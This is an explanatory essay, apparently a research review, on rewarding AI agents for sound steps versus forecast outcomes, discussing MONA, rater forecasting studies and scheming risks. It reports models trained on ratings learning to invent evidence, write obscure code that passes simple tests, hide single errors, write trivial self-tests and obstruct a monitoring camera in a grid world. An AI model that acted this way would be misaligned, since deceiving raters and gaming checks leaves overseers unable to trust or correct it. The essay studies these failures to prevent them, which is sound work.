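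The process scores were reasonable. The researchers chose the measures of activity because they had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, and people who reported using the recommended habits more often were again more accurate. Yet people judged on process made worse forecasts than people judged on accuracy, and the gap grew over the season, perhaps because the accuracy group was freer to abandon habits that weren't working.

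The differences between individuals were small, and Chang and colleagues acknowledge that a better set of process scores might have changed the results. Their tournament also provided regular feedback on accuracy, which suits outcome accountability. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation that Tetlock supervised, found that accountability generally didn't improve judgment on highly random or politically charged tasks, and sometimes made it worse.

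This suggests holding step raters accountable for forecasts and judgments of soundness in different ways. A forecast can be checked against the result, but a judgment of soundness can only be checked through the rater's reasons, since the result doesn't show whether the step was justified. Developers who require raters to give reasons should therefore have someone check those reasons against the evidence, because raters who explain themselves persuasively don't necessarily judge better.

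### Exams and journals

Schools and scientific journals have ways to judge how someone did a piece of work separately from how it turned out. Mathematics examiners, for example, often divide the marks for a question between method and accuracy.

Suppose an exam asks students to solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0 and gives one mark each for trying to factor the left side using two numbers that multiply to 6, finding the correct factors, and finding the correct solutions. A student who writes (x − 2)(x − 3) and finishes the problem gets all three marks. A student who writes (x − 1)(x − 6) gets only the first, because 1 × 6 = 6 but the factors are wrong. A student who uses the false rule about prime factors gets only the mark for the solutions.

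A method mark rewards a good choice of approach even if the student makes an error in carrying it out, so it isn't quite a mark for soundness. The last two students have the same total for opposite reasons, so a teacher needs to see the separate marks to know what each of them did.

Many examiners also give follow-through marks, which reward correct work based on an earlier mistake. An examiner could penalise the literacy agent for copying test scores wrongly and still give it full marks for averaging them correctly, whereas under Fan and colleagues' rules, both steps are wrong. Examiners who give follow-through marks come closer to judging each step by itself, although they would also reward an agent for building carefully on data it should have noticed was false.

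Examiners can do this because they know the answer and can list acceptable methods in advance, which scientific reviewers usually can't. Some journals therefore offer registered reports, in which reviewers assess the question and the planned methods before the researchers collect any data. If the plan is good enough, the journal agrees in principle to publish the study whatever the results.

Reviewing a study's plan before its results are known should prevent the bias towards positive findings in the peer-review experiments, because reviewers haven't seen the findings. But the findings they expect can still influence them. They also have to judge whether the plan can answer the question, which may mean forecasting how many people will take part or drop out.

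Other journals, such as *PLOS ONE*, ask reviewers whether a study is technically sound and leave readers to decide how important it is. This removes a question that would encourage reviewers to think about where the work might lead. But reviewers normally see the results, so a positive finding could still make the methods look better.

Someone rating an agent's step could combine the two approaches by judging only whether the step is sound, before any results exist. But sound work can be pointless, such as multiplying both sides of an equation by x when that doesn't help solve it. Journal readers can ignore a careful study that nobody needed, whereas rewarding an agent for such work would make it propose more of it.

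### A rating form for the pilot study

A form with separate scores would let a developer collect both kinds of judgment without mixing them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues similarly suggest collecting several sets of preferences. Partial return can show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while regret can show that buying a ticket was a bad decision, so together they contain more information than either alone.

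In the example below, the research agent has proposed two versions of the six-month literacy pilot, one with a comparison group and one without. The scores are invented.

| Question on the form | With comparison group | Without comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| **Validity:** How well does the evidence the agent had justify this plan, from 0 to 10? | 8 | 3 |
| **Forecast:** How likely is a funder to pay for a full trial within a year of the pilot? | 45% | 70% |
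| **Confidence:** How likely is another rater with the same evidence to give a validity score within 1 point of yours? | 80% | 60% |

A plan's validity score is the sum of up to 2 points for asking a question that earlier studies haven't settled, 3 for a design that suits the question, 2 for a correct calculation of how many learners it needs, 2 for a suitable reading test and 1 for a proper consent procedure. Both plans lose 2 points because the agent chose a reading test made for children. The plan without a comparison group also loses 3 for its design and 2 because its calculation assumes a comparison the plan can't make.

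The rater nevertheless expects this plan to attract more funding, because any improvement will look like an effect of the tutoring.

The developer would use only the validity score as the reward, perhaps dividing it by 10 to give 0.8 and 0.3. Training would then favour the pilot with a comparison group. If the developer used the forecast instead, the rewards would be 0.45 and 0.70, and the agent would learn to leave the comparison group out. This predicted-outcome reward would favour misleading research even though no actual result had influenced the rating.

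Whether a form can separate soundness from expected success depends on what it asks raters to forecast. If it asked how likely each pilot was to show correctly whether the tutoring works, the pilot with a comparison group would probably score higher on both. But a developer may not be able to check that forecast for years, whereas anyone can see whether a funder has paid for a trial.

People could still consult the forecasts when they decide which of two equally sound pilots to run, since validity scores can't show which is more worthwhile. With myopic training, the agent would get no extra reward if they chose its pilot. The developer could also use the eventual result to score the rater. If the funder paid for a full trial after the pilot that had a comparison group, the forecast of 45% would get a Brier score of 0.55² + 0.55² = 0.605. This would help the rater learn to forecast, but the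 developer must not go back and change the agent's reward.

A low confidence score would be a reason to ask another rater, but it shouldn't reduce the reward, because the agent would then learn to avoid steps that are hard to judge, including some good ones. The developer should also treat all raters alike when asking for explanations, since Hoffmann and colleagues found that having to explain an estimate lowered people's confidence without clearly changing their accuracy.

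### How the forecast could get into the validity score

Giving soundness and expected success separate boxes on a form doesn't guarantee that raters will judge them separately. Changing the question didn't stop people from considering where a path left the van. Similarly, a rater who expects a pilot to succeed might give it the benefit of the doubt on whether the reading test is suitable.

Raters might also deliberately let expected success affect their validity scores. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people changed their answers when they thought they would be used to train an AI system. A rater who knows that only validity counts as reward, and who badly wants the more promising pilot to win, can raise its validity score.

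The developer could test whether raters are scoring expected success by changing the forecast without changing the plan's soundness. Suppose all the raters see the same plan, but half also learn that staff at one of the colleges announced a strike after the agent submitted the plan. The strike makes success less likely, but the agent couldn't have known about it, so both groups should give the plan the same validity score.

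Suppose the news lowers the average forecast from 50% to 30%, and the average validity score from 7.8 to 7.0. The validity score then falls by 0.4 points for every 10-point fall in the forecast. If other forecasts have the same effect, the pilot without a comparison group gains 1 point of validity from its 25-point advantage in the forecast. That wouldn't be enough to close the 5-point gap between the two pilots, but it could easily determine which of two plans of similar quality scores higher.

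If the test finds an effect like this, the developer could have different people fill in the validity and forecast boxes. This would stop raters from adjusting one answer to fit the other, though someone rating validity could still make a private forecast. Training would probably help more than a reminder at the top of the form, judging by the van experiments. The most useful practice examples would be sound plans that are unlikely to succeed and unsound plans that are likely to.

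Some forecasts can also enter the ratings through the criteria, as when the agent chooses the number of learners based on the improvement it expects to find. The developer could avoid this by deciding in advance on the smallest improvement that would make the tutoring worth paying for. The rater would then only have to check whether the agent had used that figure correctly.

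## What raters rely on when they cannot foresee the result

The rating form for the literacy pilot asks for a forecast, which is useful only if raters have some idea how a step will turn out. Top Go players had no idea how AlphaGo's 37th move would turn out. Few steps are that unusual, but recent studies suggest that even experts often do little better than guessing when they predict the results of more ordinary work. It therefore matters what raters rely on instead.

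### Foreseeing results from partial work

Predicting a model's answer from its reasoning is one of the shortest forecasts a rater could make. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, gave seven graduate students in computer science 60 cases in which someone had asked a model for something harmful, such as advice on smuggling drugs. The students read all of the model's written reasoning, then predicted whether its answer would be safe (usually a refusal) or unsafe. Some first received 100 cases with the correct predictions to learn from.

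| Group | Accuracy | F1 score | Agreement (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received 100 solved cases | 76% | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| Received none | 78% | 0.57 | 0.50 |

The F1 score measures how well the students picked out the safe answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. κ measures how much the students agreed, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The accuracy figures look better than they are, because up to 75% of the answers in the researchers' data were unsafe. If 45 of the 60 answers were unsafe, someone who always predicted "unsafe" would be right 75% of the time without reading anything. A student who found 8 of the 15 safe answers and mistook 7 unsafe ones for safe would have an accuracy of 77% and an F1 score of 0.53, similar to the real students' scores.

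In interviews afterwards, some students said they had judged by the length of the reasoning or by words such as "illegal", but found that neither was consistent. A model might call a request illegal and then fulfil it. The solved cases didn't help, and may have encouraged students to see patterns that weren't there, although the difference between the groups is small for seven people. A simple statistical classifier trained on the same 100 cases did better using the model's internal activity instead of its text, so the answers were partly predictable from information the students couldn't see.

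People also find it hard to tell which steps in a model's reasoning influence later ones, which they need to do if they rate the reasoning by where it leads. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) changed the text to measure which steps influenced later ones, and asked people to identify those steps. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On the questions where they agreed most, the majority answer was right only 42% of the time.

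The models in both studies may not reach their answers by the reasoning they write down, so people might be better at judging a research plan. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested this in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* with 43 ideas for research on language models, 19 from human researchers and 24 from an AI model. After experts scored the written proposals from 1 to 10, the team randomly assigned each idea to someone who spent about 100 hours carrying it out. Experts then reviewed the resulting papers without knowing whether a person or a model had thought of the idea.

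| Source of the idea | Expected effectiveness | Effectiveness once carried out | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | 4.8 | 4.8 | 0.02 |
| AI model | 6.0 | 4.1 | 0.17 |

The reviewers expected too much of the AI model's ideas. Their average for the human ideas was almost exactly right, but they couldn't tell which of those ideas would work better (the correlation was 0.02). With so few ideas, the true correlations could be much higher. The scores are also averages of a few reviewers' opinions, and random disagreement between them would lower any correlation.

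An easier task is to say which of two ideas will work better. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) recruited 25 experts to do this for 45 pairs of published ideas, with five experts judging each pair. The majority picked the idea that did better on standard tests 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. The researchers also used these same answers to identify the best expert on each topic, and even those experts were right only 60.0% of the time.

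These pairs were hard, and a sample of 45 leaves a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. But an AI system trained on the results of earlier papers was right about 64.4% of the same pairs and 77% of a larger set of 1,585, so the descriptions contained clues that the experts missed or misread.

The experts sided with their group's majority 75.1% of the time, but most of this agreement could have come from counting each expert's own vote. If five people each toss a coin, an average of 3.44 of them, or 69%, will be in the majority. The 75.1% figure is therefore weak evidence that the experts shared a standard, even a wrong one.

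Stronger agreement among raters wouldn't prove that they can foresee results either. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) collected safety researchers' preferences between research proposals written by an AI model. The researchers agreed an estimated 53% of the time before discussing the proposals. Agreement rose to 68% among preferences that researchers still felt strongly about after a discussion, and to 77% for the final 92 pairs, whose scores differed by at least two points out of five.

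Nobody carried out these proposals to see which worked better, so the 77% figure measures only how often experts agree. Some of their disagreements were about how well a technique would work, which suggests they were partly trying to forecast. Others arose because someone had misread a proposal. Discussion can correct a misreading, but it can also lead two people to agree on a mistaken forecast.

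### Answering an easier question

People often deal with a hard question by answering an easier one, usually without noticing. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick called this attribute substitution. A supervisor who can't tell whether a literacy pilot will succeed may put its chance of success at 70% because the proposal sounds expert, and would sincerely call that number a forecast.

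Some reviewers in Si and colleagues' study openly answered a different question. One found an idea hard to predict and wrote that, "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough", it would be a solid paper. The reviewer judged how good the idea would be if it worked, but not how likely it was to work. Suppose one plan would be worth 9 points if it succeeded and has a 10% chance of success, while another would be worth 6 and has a 70% chance. If failure is worth nothing, their expected values are 0.9 and 4.2, but a reviewer who assumes success will prefer the first.

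The reviewers didn't rely on the soundness of the experiments either. When they had only the proposals, they said little about the experiments' design, whereas reviewers of the finished papers noticed missing comparisons, unsuitable measures and high costs. One proposal relied on a dataset that didn't exist, which someone discovered when they tried to use it.

Substituting an easier question can be harmless if the easier question is a good one. A rater who can't foresee whether a lemma will help prove a theorem may check whether it is true instead, and the people who labelled steps in mathematics seem to have done something similar. The risk is greater when the easiest thing to judge is the writing. People tend to find a statement more believable when it is easy to take in (psychologists call this ease processing fluency). A confident tone can also make a statement more believable.

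*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested the effect of tone. The researchers gave language models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or with authority, then asked paid raters to mark factual errors. The raters' instructions encouraged them to look facts up. The researchers also carefully checked a sample of the answers themselves. The table leaves out the models' refusals.

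| Tone | Answers with factual errors, according to raters | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Usual | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers contained the most errors, but raters found the fewest in them. The cautious answers were often shorter and made fewer claims, which may be why they contained fewer errors. The researchers knew what they were testing, so their own marks aren't an unbiased standard. Still, a difference in strictness alone wouldn't easily explain why the two error counts move in opposite directions.

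Complicated language didn't have the same effect. The researchers found factual errors in 18.6% of the complex answers and 25.0% of the simple ones, so a rater who trusted complexity would have done slightly better. But Wen and colleagues found that mathematical complexity often misled their experts when the more complex research idea was the worse one. A cue that helps with one kind of work can therefore mislead with another, and a rater who never learns the results can't find out whether it is helping or misleading them.

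Asking separate questions doesn't fully solve the problem. In another experiment, Hosking and colleagues showed raters some answers that a model had written for a different request. The mismatch didn't make the answers any less factual, and the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request, but raters still reported more factual errors and contradictions in them. The researchers suspect that people form a first impression of the whole answer and let it influence every rating. On the pilot's rating form, a good impression of the writing could likewise raise both the validity score and the forecast.

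### What happens when training rewards the impression

A confident tone may be a reasonable clue when the writer isn't rewarded for faking it, but training on ratings does reward a model for faking it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed this effect in models that are now old and small.

The researchers trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Because human ratings are expensive, they used automatic rewards instead. For questions, these rewards imitated either people's judgments of similar answers or the preferences of chatbot users. For programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest available tests, because they had found that people checking programs mostly relied on a few simple tests.

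New evaluators then judged the models' work before and after training, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. Training increased their approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly changed how often the work was correct. The table shows how often the evaluators accepted wrong work.

| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
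| Questions, chatbot users' preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators earned more for correct judgments and spent slightly longer on programs after training than before, so laziness doesn't explain the change. More time or more expert evaluators might have helped.

When answering questions, the models learned to argue more consistently for wrong answers and to invent more convincing evidence. One made up figures about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, which an evaluator cited as a reason to agree. When writing programs, the models produced code that was harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators who couldn't follow a program had to depend on their own tests, and the model had become good at passing the kind of tests people write. One program passed every test an evaluator tried but only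 26.8% of the full set.

The researchers also trained models on whether the work was actually correct. When those models were wrong, they misled evaluators much less often, which suggests that weak ratings caused the problem rather than training itself.

### Making errors visible or hiding them

Legibility and plausibility need to be treated separately. The tangled programs became less legible, yet people found them more plausible because they passed simple tests. Readers found the arguments easier to believe but had no better way to check them.

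A smaller example is a student who wrongly factors x² − 5x + 6 into (x − 1)(x − 6), which a hurried rater may accept. If the student adds that −1 and −6 multiply to 6 and add up to −7, the rater can see that the sum should be −5. The extra working makes the step more legible but less plausible. The same working would make the correct factors, (x − 2)(x − 3), more legible and more plausible, because −2 and −3 do add up to −5.

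Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried to train models to write solutions like the one with the extra working. They count a solution as legible only if a reader would spot any error in it, which is a stricter standard than being easy to follow. They first trained a model only to get the right answers to grade-school mathematics problems. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. As this training went on, people who had 45 seconds to check a solution became slower and less accurate.

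Their alternative was a game between a large model and a much smaller one that checked its solutions. The large model earned reward for convincing the checker, with correct solutions when it played a helpful solver and with incorrect ones when it played a sneaky solver. After each round, the researchers trained a new checker on examples that included the latest misleading solutions, so wrong solutions became harder to pass off as right.

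People also became faster and more accurate at checking the helpful solutions, although no people took part in the training. By the end, these solutions were about as easy to check as the original model's and more often correct, but less often correct than those of the model trained only for right answers. The researchers call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

The same training also produced a solver skilled at deception. Its early solutions contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones hid a single error in otherwise sound work, such as a sentence wrongly translated into an equation. People seemed to catch fewer of these errors as training continued, though this comes from a pilot study that the researchers say had design flaws. A developer who used only the helpful solver would benefit from its clearer solutions, but a rater couldn't tell from a clear layout alone which solver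 had written them.

The checker's ability also mattered. A checker with a thousandth of the large model's computing power worked well, but when the checker had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced poor solutions. The researchers suspect that a checker can be too weak to verify the work. If the same is true of people, clearer writing will help raters only with steps within their ability to check.

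Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to avoid the tax by using one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution to make it easier to check, without changing the answer. In their experiment, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the rewritten solutions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a single model trained with roughly Kirchner and colleagues' method. The rewritten solutions looked shorter and better organised, but Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found them easier to check.

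Dividing the work creates another difficulty for someone rating steps, because the second model writes the explanation for an answer it had to keep, and the first model may have reached that answer differently. Kim and Lee reduce this danger by penalising rewritten solutions that are convincing when the answer is wrong, which requires knowing the right answer. Kirchner and colleagues also used problems with known answers. Nobody has an answer key for the literacy pilot, so neither method can yet teach an agent to reveal the weaknesses in its proposals.

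Without such training, more explanation may only make people more trusting. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which people judged an AI model's answers without being able to verify them. Showing them the model's reasoning, or an explanation written afterwards, made them more likely to accept its answers, right or wrong. Only a dual explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Rating a pilot study is more like this experiment than like checking school mathematics, because the rater has only the agent's own account to judge the proposal by.

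### Whether a failed forecast is still a forecast

Ngo could accept all of this evidence. A supervisor who trusts a confident proposal and expects it to succeed is still forecasting, even if the forecast is poor. Ngo argued only that training a capable agent step by step requires good forecasts, not that people can make them. If experts can't foresee which research ideas will work, that is another reason to doubt that their ratings could teach an agent to do better research than they can.

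But a rating can measure something other than what the supervisor intended. Suppose the literacy agent submits the same pilot in two versions, one worded cautiously and the other confidently. Suppose also that raters put the chance of a useful result at 45% for the cautious version and 60% for the confident one, and score their validity at 6.5 and 7.2 out of 10. Both versions describe the same plan and evidence, so the plan's soundness and prospects are the same, and the differences in the ratings come only from the wording.

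A developer could run this comparison alongside the earlier test, in which some raters learn about a strike at one of the colleges. The strike test shows whether an expected result affects the validity score, but not whether the expectation came from the agent's tone. If a plainer version of the proposal gets a lower score, the developer could have someone rewrite all proposals in the same style before raters see them. This would remove differences in tone, but not invented evidence or a convincing argument with a hidden flaw.

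Raters can still check much of the plan for soundness, so the wording won't explain the whole rating. But some of the rating depends on questions they can't foresee the answers to, such as whether the pilot is worth six months. On those questions, the agent can raise its score by being more persuasive, and the score is neither a judgment of soundness nor a useful forecast.

Models can learn to make wrong work convincing even when later results are kept out of the rating. This happened in the experiments on misleading answers and programs, where training rewarded each piece of work by itself. It is called single-step reward hacking, and raters who can't foresee the result are especially vulnerable to it.

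## Whether rewarding predicted results brings back the incentive to game training

Rewarding predicted results affects three dangers differently. An agent can exploit a single rating by making its work look better than it is. Training might reward an agent for setting up a later reward over several steps. It might also give the agent goals that extend beyond the episode (one run of a task in training), which would make scheming possible.

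### Setting up a later reward

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether MONA stops agents from cheating over several steps. They trained some agents in the ordinary way and others with MONA. Both kinds got the same ratings.

In one task, a language model read a description of a short program, wrote ten tests for it and then wrote the program. A second model rated the tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, but not for how well they covered different cases. The reward for writing the program was the share of the first model's own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for length. The first model was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement during training.

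In an invented example, trivial and thorough tests both get a rating of 1, and the agent's program passes all the trivial tests but only 70% of the thorough ones. Ordinary training adds the pass rate to the rating, so it favours trivial tests, which total 2, over thorough ones, which total 1.7. Under MONA, the agent's choice of tests is rewarded only by the rating, which is 1 either way, so the agent has no reason to switch to trivial tests.

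After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was cheating. When a problem asked for a program that sorts a list, the agent wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent scored lower on its own tests but higher on a thorough set of tests that the researchers had kept back. They ran each kind of training ten times.

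A person reading the ten tests would have noticed that they were identical, and the rater approved them only because its instructions didn't mention coverage. But the problem was harder to see earlier in training. For a program that had to capitalise the first and last letters of every word, the ordinary agent's tests all used a single word or an empty text, while the MONA agent's included whole sentences.

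The loan task gave a similar result. The ordinary agent came to depend on an attribute it wasn't supposed to use, and the MONA agent did not. When the researchers changed only that attribute, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply and the MONA agent's stayed about the same.

Neither experiment relied much on forecasts, so the results mainly show what happens when later rewards no longer reach earlier steps.

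### Explicit forecasts in a grid world

The block-pushing grid world did use forecasts. The agent earned 1 point for each block it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 for each move. Suppose it can push one block in after 5 moves, or obstruct the camera first and push two in after 12 moves. Honest play earns 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 and cheating earns 2 − 0.12 = 1.88, so ordinary training favours cheating.

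To set the approval ratings, the researchers worked out the best strategy under a corrected reward, which subtracts a point for a second block. Cheating would then earn 1 − 1 − 0.12 = −0.12. They rated each move by how much this honest strategy would earn on average from then on. A MONA agent trained with these ratings learned to push in one block and stop.

In another experiment, the researchers started with an agent that always cheated and trained it with MONA. It stopped cheating and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as an agent starting from scratch. This suggests that the earlier result wasn't only because the agent had never discovered the trick.

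These forecasts were perfect, which no human rater's would be. Very noisy forecasts were worse for safety than no forecasts. A wasted move reduces the reward by only 0.01, so a forecast error of 0.5 can easily make a step toward the camera look like the best one. Without approval, the agent had to look further ahead to finish the task, but it was better at avoiding the trick.

When the trick took more steps, because the agent needed more blocks to hide the hole from the camera, the researchers could let the agent look further ahead before it started cheating. A developer can't rely on this, because nobody knows how many steps an undiscovered trick takes.

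In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, the independent researcher Nathan Heath replaced the perfect forecasts with learned ones. One simple classifier estimated the chance that a move was part of the intended behaviour, and another estimated the chance that it was part of cheating. The approval was the first estimate minus the second, so a move with estimates of 0.6 and 0.2 got 0.4. The table compares Heath's best run with the original results.

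| Training | Intended behaviour | Cheating | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.7% | 91.5% | About 1 million |
| MONA with perfect forecasts | 99.9% | 0% | About 1 million |
| MONA with learned forecasts | 11.9% | 0% | 1,536 |

The agent in the last row did not cheat, but this is weak evidence of safety because it had about 650 times less training than the others and mostly failed at the task. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat, and that longer training might produce either a capable agent or a cheating one. Most of the results also come from single runs.

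This study is also harder to apply to human raters because one of its classifiers had learned to recognise cheating from labelled examples, whereas the main attraction of MONA is that the rater doesn't have to recognise it. A more relevant test would use forecasts from people who had never seen the trick.

### Running the task instead of forecasting it

The incentive to cheat came back in the loan task when Farquhar and colleagues replaced the rating with the score a frozen model earned from the agent's text. They explain that using a frozen model removes the agent's reason to cooperate with its own later steps, but the agent still has a reason to influence the frozen model.

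They also checked how much of the ordinary agent's cheating depended on its two steps working together. They gave its texts to a frozen model and compared that model's score with the agent's own. Early in training the gap was small, so any reader would have reacted to the text similarly. Later the gap grew because the agent had learned to pick up cues in its own writing that the frozen model missed. Scoring with a frozen model can therefore prevent the later kind of cheating but still reward the earlier kind.

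Rewarding predicted outcomes brings back the multi-step incentive only to the extent that the predictions include the effects of tricks the person making them doesn't understand. A sensible person's vague forecast is therefore safer in this respect than a machine's accurate one.

### Persuading the rater now

By contrast, a person with only a vague idea of the result is easier to mislead through persuasion than one who has seen it, and myopic training does nothing to prevent this.

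In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, Byrnes describes how the problem could develop. The agent learns to explain why it proposes each step, which at first helps the person checking it. The explanations gradually become more elaborate, then subtly manipulative, and finally false wherever the person can't check them.

Liang and colleagues tested the effect of such training on 200 people, who pretended to shop for products with hidden features, such as a television that had to have 8K resolution. Half of them used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and the other half used one trained on ratings that simulated customers gave after seeing a simulated result. The participants rated the chatbot after making their choice, and again after learning whether the product met their needs.

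The real benefit was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. The benefit of buying a suitable product was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. A customer who paid $500 for a suitable product when the cheapest suitable one cost $400 would get a benefit of 0.8.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated results |
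|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (buyers could return the product) | 64% | 23% |

Customers rated both chatbots about equally until they learned what they had bought. With the chatbot trained on simulated results, customers who gave higher immediate ratings also tended to get more real benefit. With the one trained on people's forecasts, there was no significant relationship between immediate ratings and real benefit. Training on these forecasts seems to have made them less informative.

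This is stronger evidence than the simulated customers provided during training, although nobody spent their own money and the chatbots' replies were written in advance. Training on simulated results also helped outside shopping. On a standard test of whether models avoid making things up, the average score rose from 0.44 to 0.50 after this training, but fell slightly to 0.43 when models were trained on immediate ratings instead.

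### Why simulated results help in one case and hurt in the other

To see what the simulation changes, suppose a television has a 30% chance of meeting a customer's needs, and buying it is worth 1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't. On average the purchase is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so an honest chatbot would advise against it and the customer would get 0.

A dishonest chatbot convinces the customer that the chance is 90%. The customer now expects a benefit of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and rates the chatbot highly, so ratings based on the customer's forecast reward lying. If customers see a simulated result before rating, the lie has an average benefit of −0.4, and honest advice does better.

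The simulation doesn't have to be accurate for this to work, because Liang and colleagues don't show the simulator what the chatbot said. If the simulator wrongly gives the television a 40% chance, it will do so whether or not the chatbot lies.

Farquhar and colleagues disagree with using this method for future systems that are much more capable than people. They accept that it addresses misleading answers, which need only one step, but their loan experiment shows how ratings after a simulated result can reward cheating over several steps. They would keep raters from seeing results and use other methods to address persuasion.

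The table applies both kinds of rating to the literacy agent's choice of reading test.

| What the agent does | Supervisor forecasts the result | Supervisor sees a simulated result |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a false claim about its test | Rewards it if the claim is convincing | Sees that learners find the test unsuitable |
| Chooses a test whose words it plans to teach | Gives no extra reward unless the choice seems useful | Rewards it because the scores look excellent |

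The incentive to game training depends on whether the agent can influence the result that the supervisor sees. In real tasks, it can usually influence some results but not others. A developer could perhaps show supervisors only results that the agent cannot influence, such as whether adults outside the study find the test confusing. Nobody has tried this in either set of experiments, and it would require knowing what the agent can influence.

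Another possibility is to ask the agent for a forecast and reward it for being right. In *Recursive forecasting*, Arun imagines a model whose developers could check only its predictions about the next month or so. They had to judge its longer-range predictions immediately, by how good they looked. The model's short-range predictions are excellent, but its long-range ones are polished and wrong because training never rewarded it for getting those right.

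Arun suggests breaking a long forecast into a chain of shorter ones. If a funder will decide on the literacy trial in four months, the model first predicts what it will forecast a month from now. The developers score that prediction a month later and repeat the process each month, then score the last forecast against the funder's actual decision. The model gets each reward within a month, and its best strategy each time is to predict the real decision.

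This might give a supervisor more honest forecasts, but Arun warns against using them to train another model. A model rewarded for favorable forecasts of a measured result has reason to tamper with the measurement. If the literacy agent's approval depended on such forecasts and it planned to teach the words on the test, an honest forecaster would correctly predict high scores. Solving the persuasion problem this way would bring back the incentive to cheat over several steps.

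### Goals that reach past the episode

Even if a model never cheats in training, training might give it goals that lead it to cheat later. Carlsmith compares two ways this could happen to a model that a company wants to use for long projects.

In the first, each episode is long. Suppose it lasts a month, and the company rewards the model for what actually happens by the end. Nothing that happens after that month can affect the reward, so training doesn't directly push the model toward longer-term goals. A model that gave up reward this month to pursue a goal for next year would score worse, though a model with such a goal could still score well as part of a plan to achieve it. Carlsmith suspects that long episodes make longer-term goals somewhat more likely anyway, but says this is partly a vague intuition.

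In the other case, the episodes are short and the company rewards the model for behaviour it expects to produce long-term results. The model's goal can then extend past the end of the episode. If a supervisor scores each email by how much it should add to profits in three years, the model may learn to care about profits in three years, even though it gets its reward within minutes. As Carlsmith puts it, the company is in a sense trying to make the model misgeneralise, because it wants the model to care about something that never affects its reward.

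Such training could also teach skills that a schemer needs, because the model would get used to reasoning about the distant future and attaching value to what happens then.

Carlsmith adds that the supervisor may not be able to tell which long-term goal the model is acquiring. A plan may look good for the company, but the supervisor can't see whether it will also harm other people. If the reward depended on what actually happened three years later, it could differ between plans that caused such harm and plans that didn't.

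Suppose one model's goal is for the literacy programme to help adults read, another's is for it to look successful so that it grows, and the two would choose the same step in 990 of 1,000 decisions. A reward based on reliable evidence of how well people learned to read would favour the first model in the other 10. A supervisor who can foresee the difference only 30% of the time would favour it in 3 and be unable to tell in the other 7. With fewer corrections, training is more likely to leave the wrong goal in place.

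This comparison gives outcome rewards an advantage by assuming that somebody measures the right thing. If the company measures only how fast the programme grows, rewarding the result after three years will reinforce the wrong goal more strongly than rewarding an imperfect forecast would.

Carlsmith also gives reasons why the danger might not arise. The model may learn to optimise the supervisor's assessments and never acquire the long-term goal. It would still be gaming its training, but only for the sake of the assessment. Or, if the supervisor is good enough, the model may score best by pursuing the intended goal, much as an employee who wants the company to do well may get better reviews than one who spends time thinking about the boss. Carlsmith still thinks models trained this way are at risk of scheming.

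### Why a good rating points to the real future

Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that the developer wants the model to have long-term goals. A model that wants a good rating has to predict what the rater will think, and the rater's view of a step depends partly on what they expect to happen. A competent rater's expectations are related to what will really happen, so the model benefits from forming its own expectations about the future. The futures it expects to be good will tend to go with high ratings, and Byrnes concludes that it will probably come to want some of those futures for their own sake.

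To see how strong this connection could be, suppose half of the possible steps would help the project, and a supervisor approves 80% of the helpful steps and 20% of the others.

| How the model chooses steps | Share that the supervisor approves |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50% |
| Always picks steps that really help | 80% |
| Always picks steps the supervisor will approve | 100% |

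A model that cares about the project does much better than one that chooses at random, so training would encourage caring about the project. But a model that cares only about approval does better still. To explain why training wouldn't eventually replace the project goal with the approval goal, Byrnes assumes that when several goals predict reward about equally well, future systems will tend to keep the one they happen to find first.

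That assumption is more plausible when the supervisor is good. If the supervisor approved 98% of the helpful steps and 2% of the others, a model that cared about the project would get 98% approval, and training would change it little. Better forecasts therefore make persuasion less rewarding, but they also make it easier for a goal about the real future to survive training. That would be good if the goal were exactly what the developer wanted, but many slightly different goals could score almost as well.

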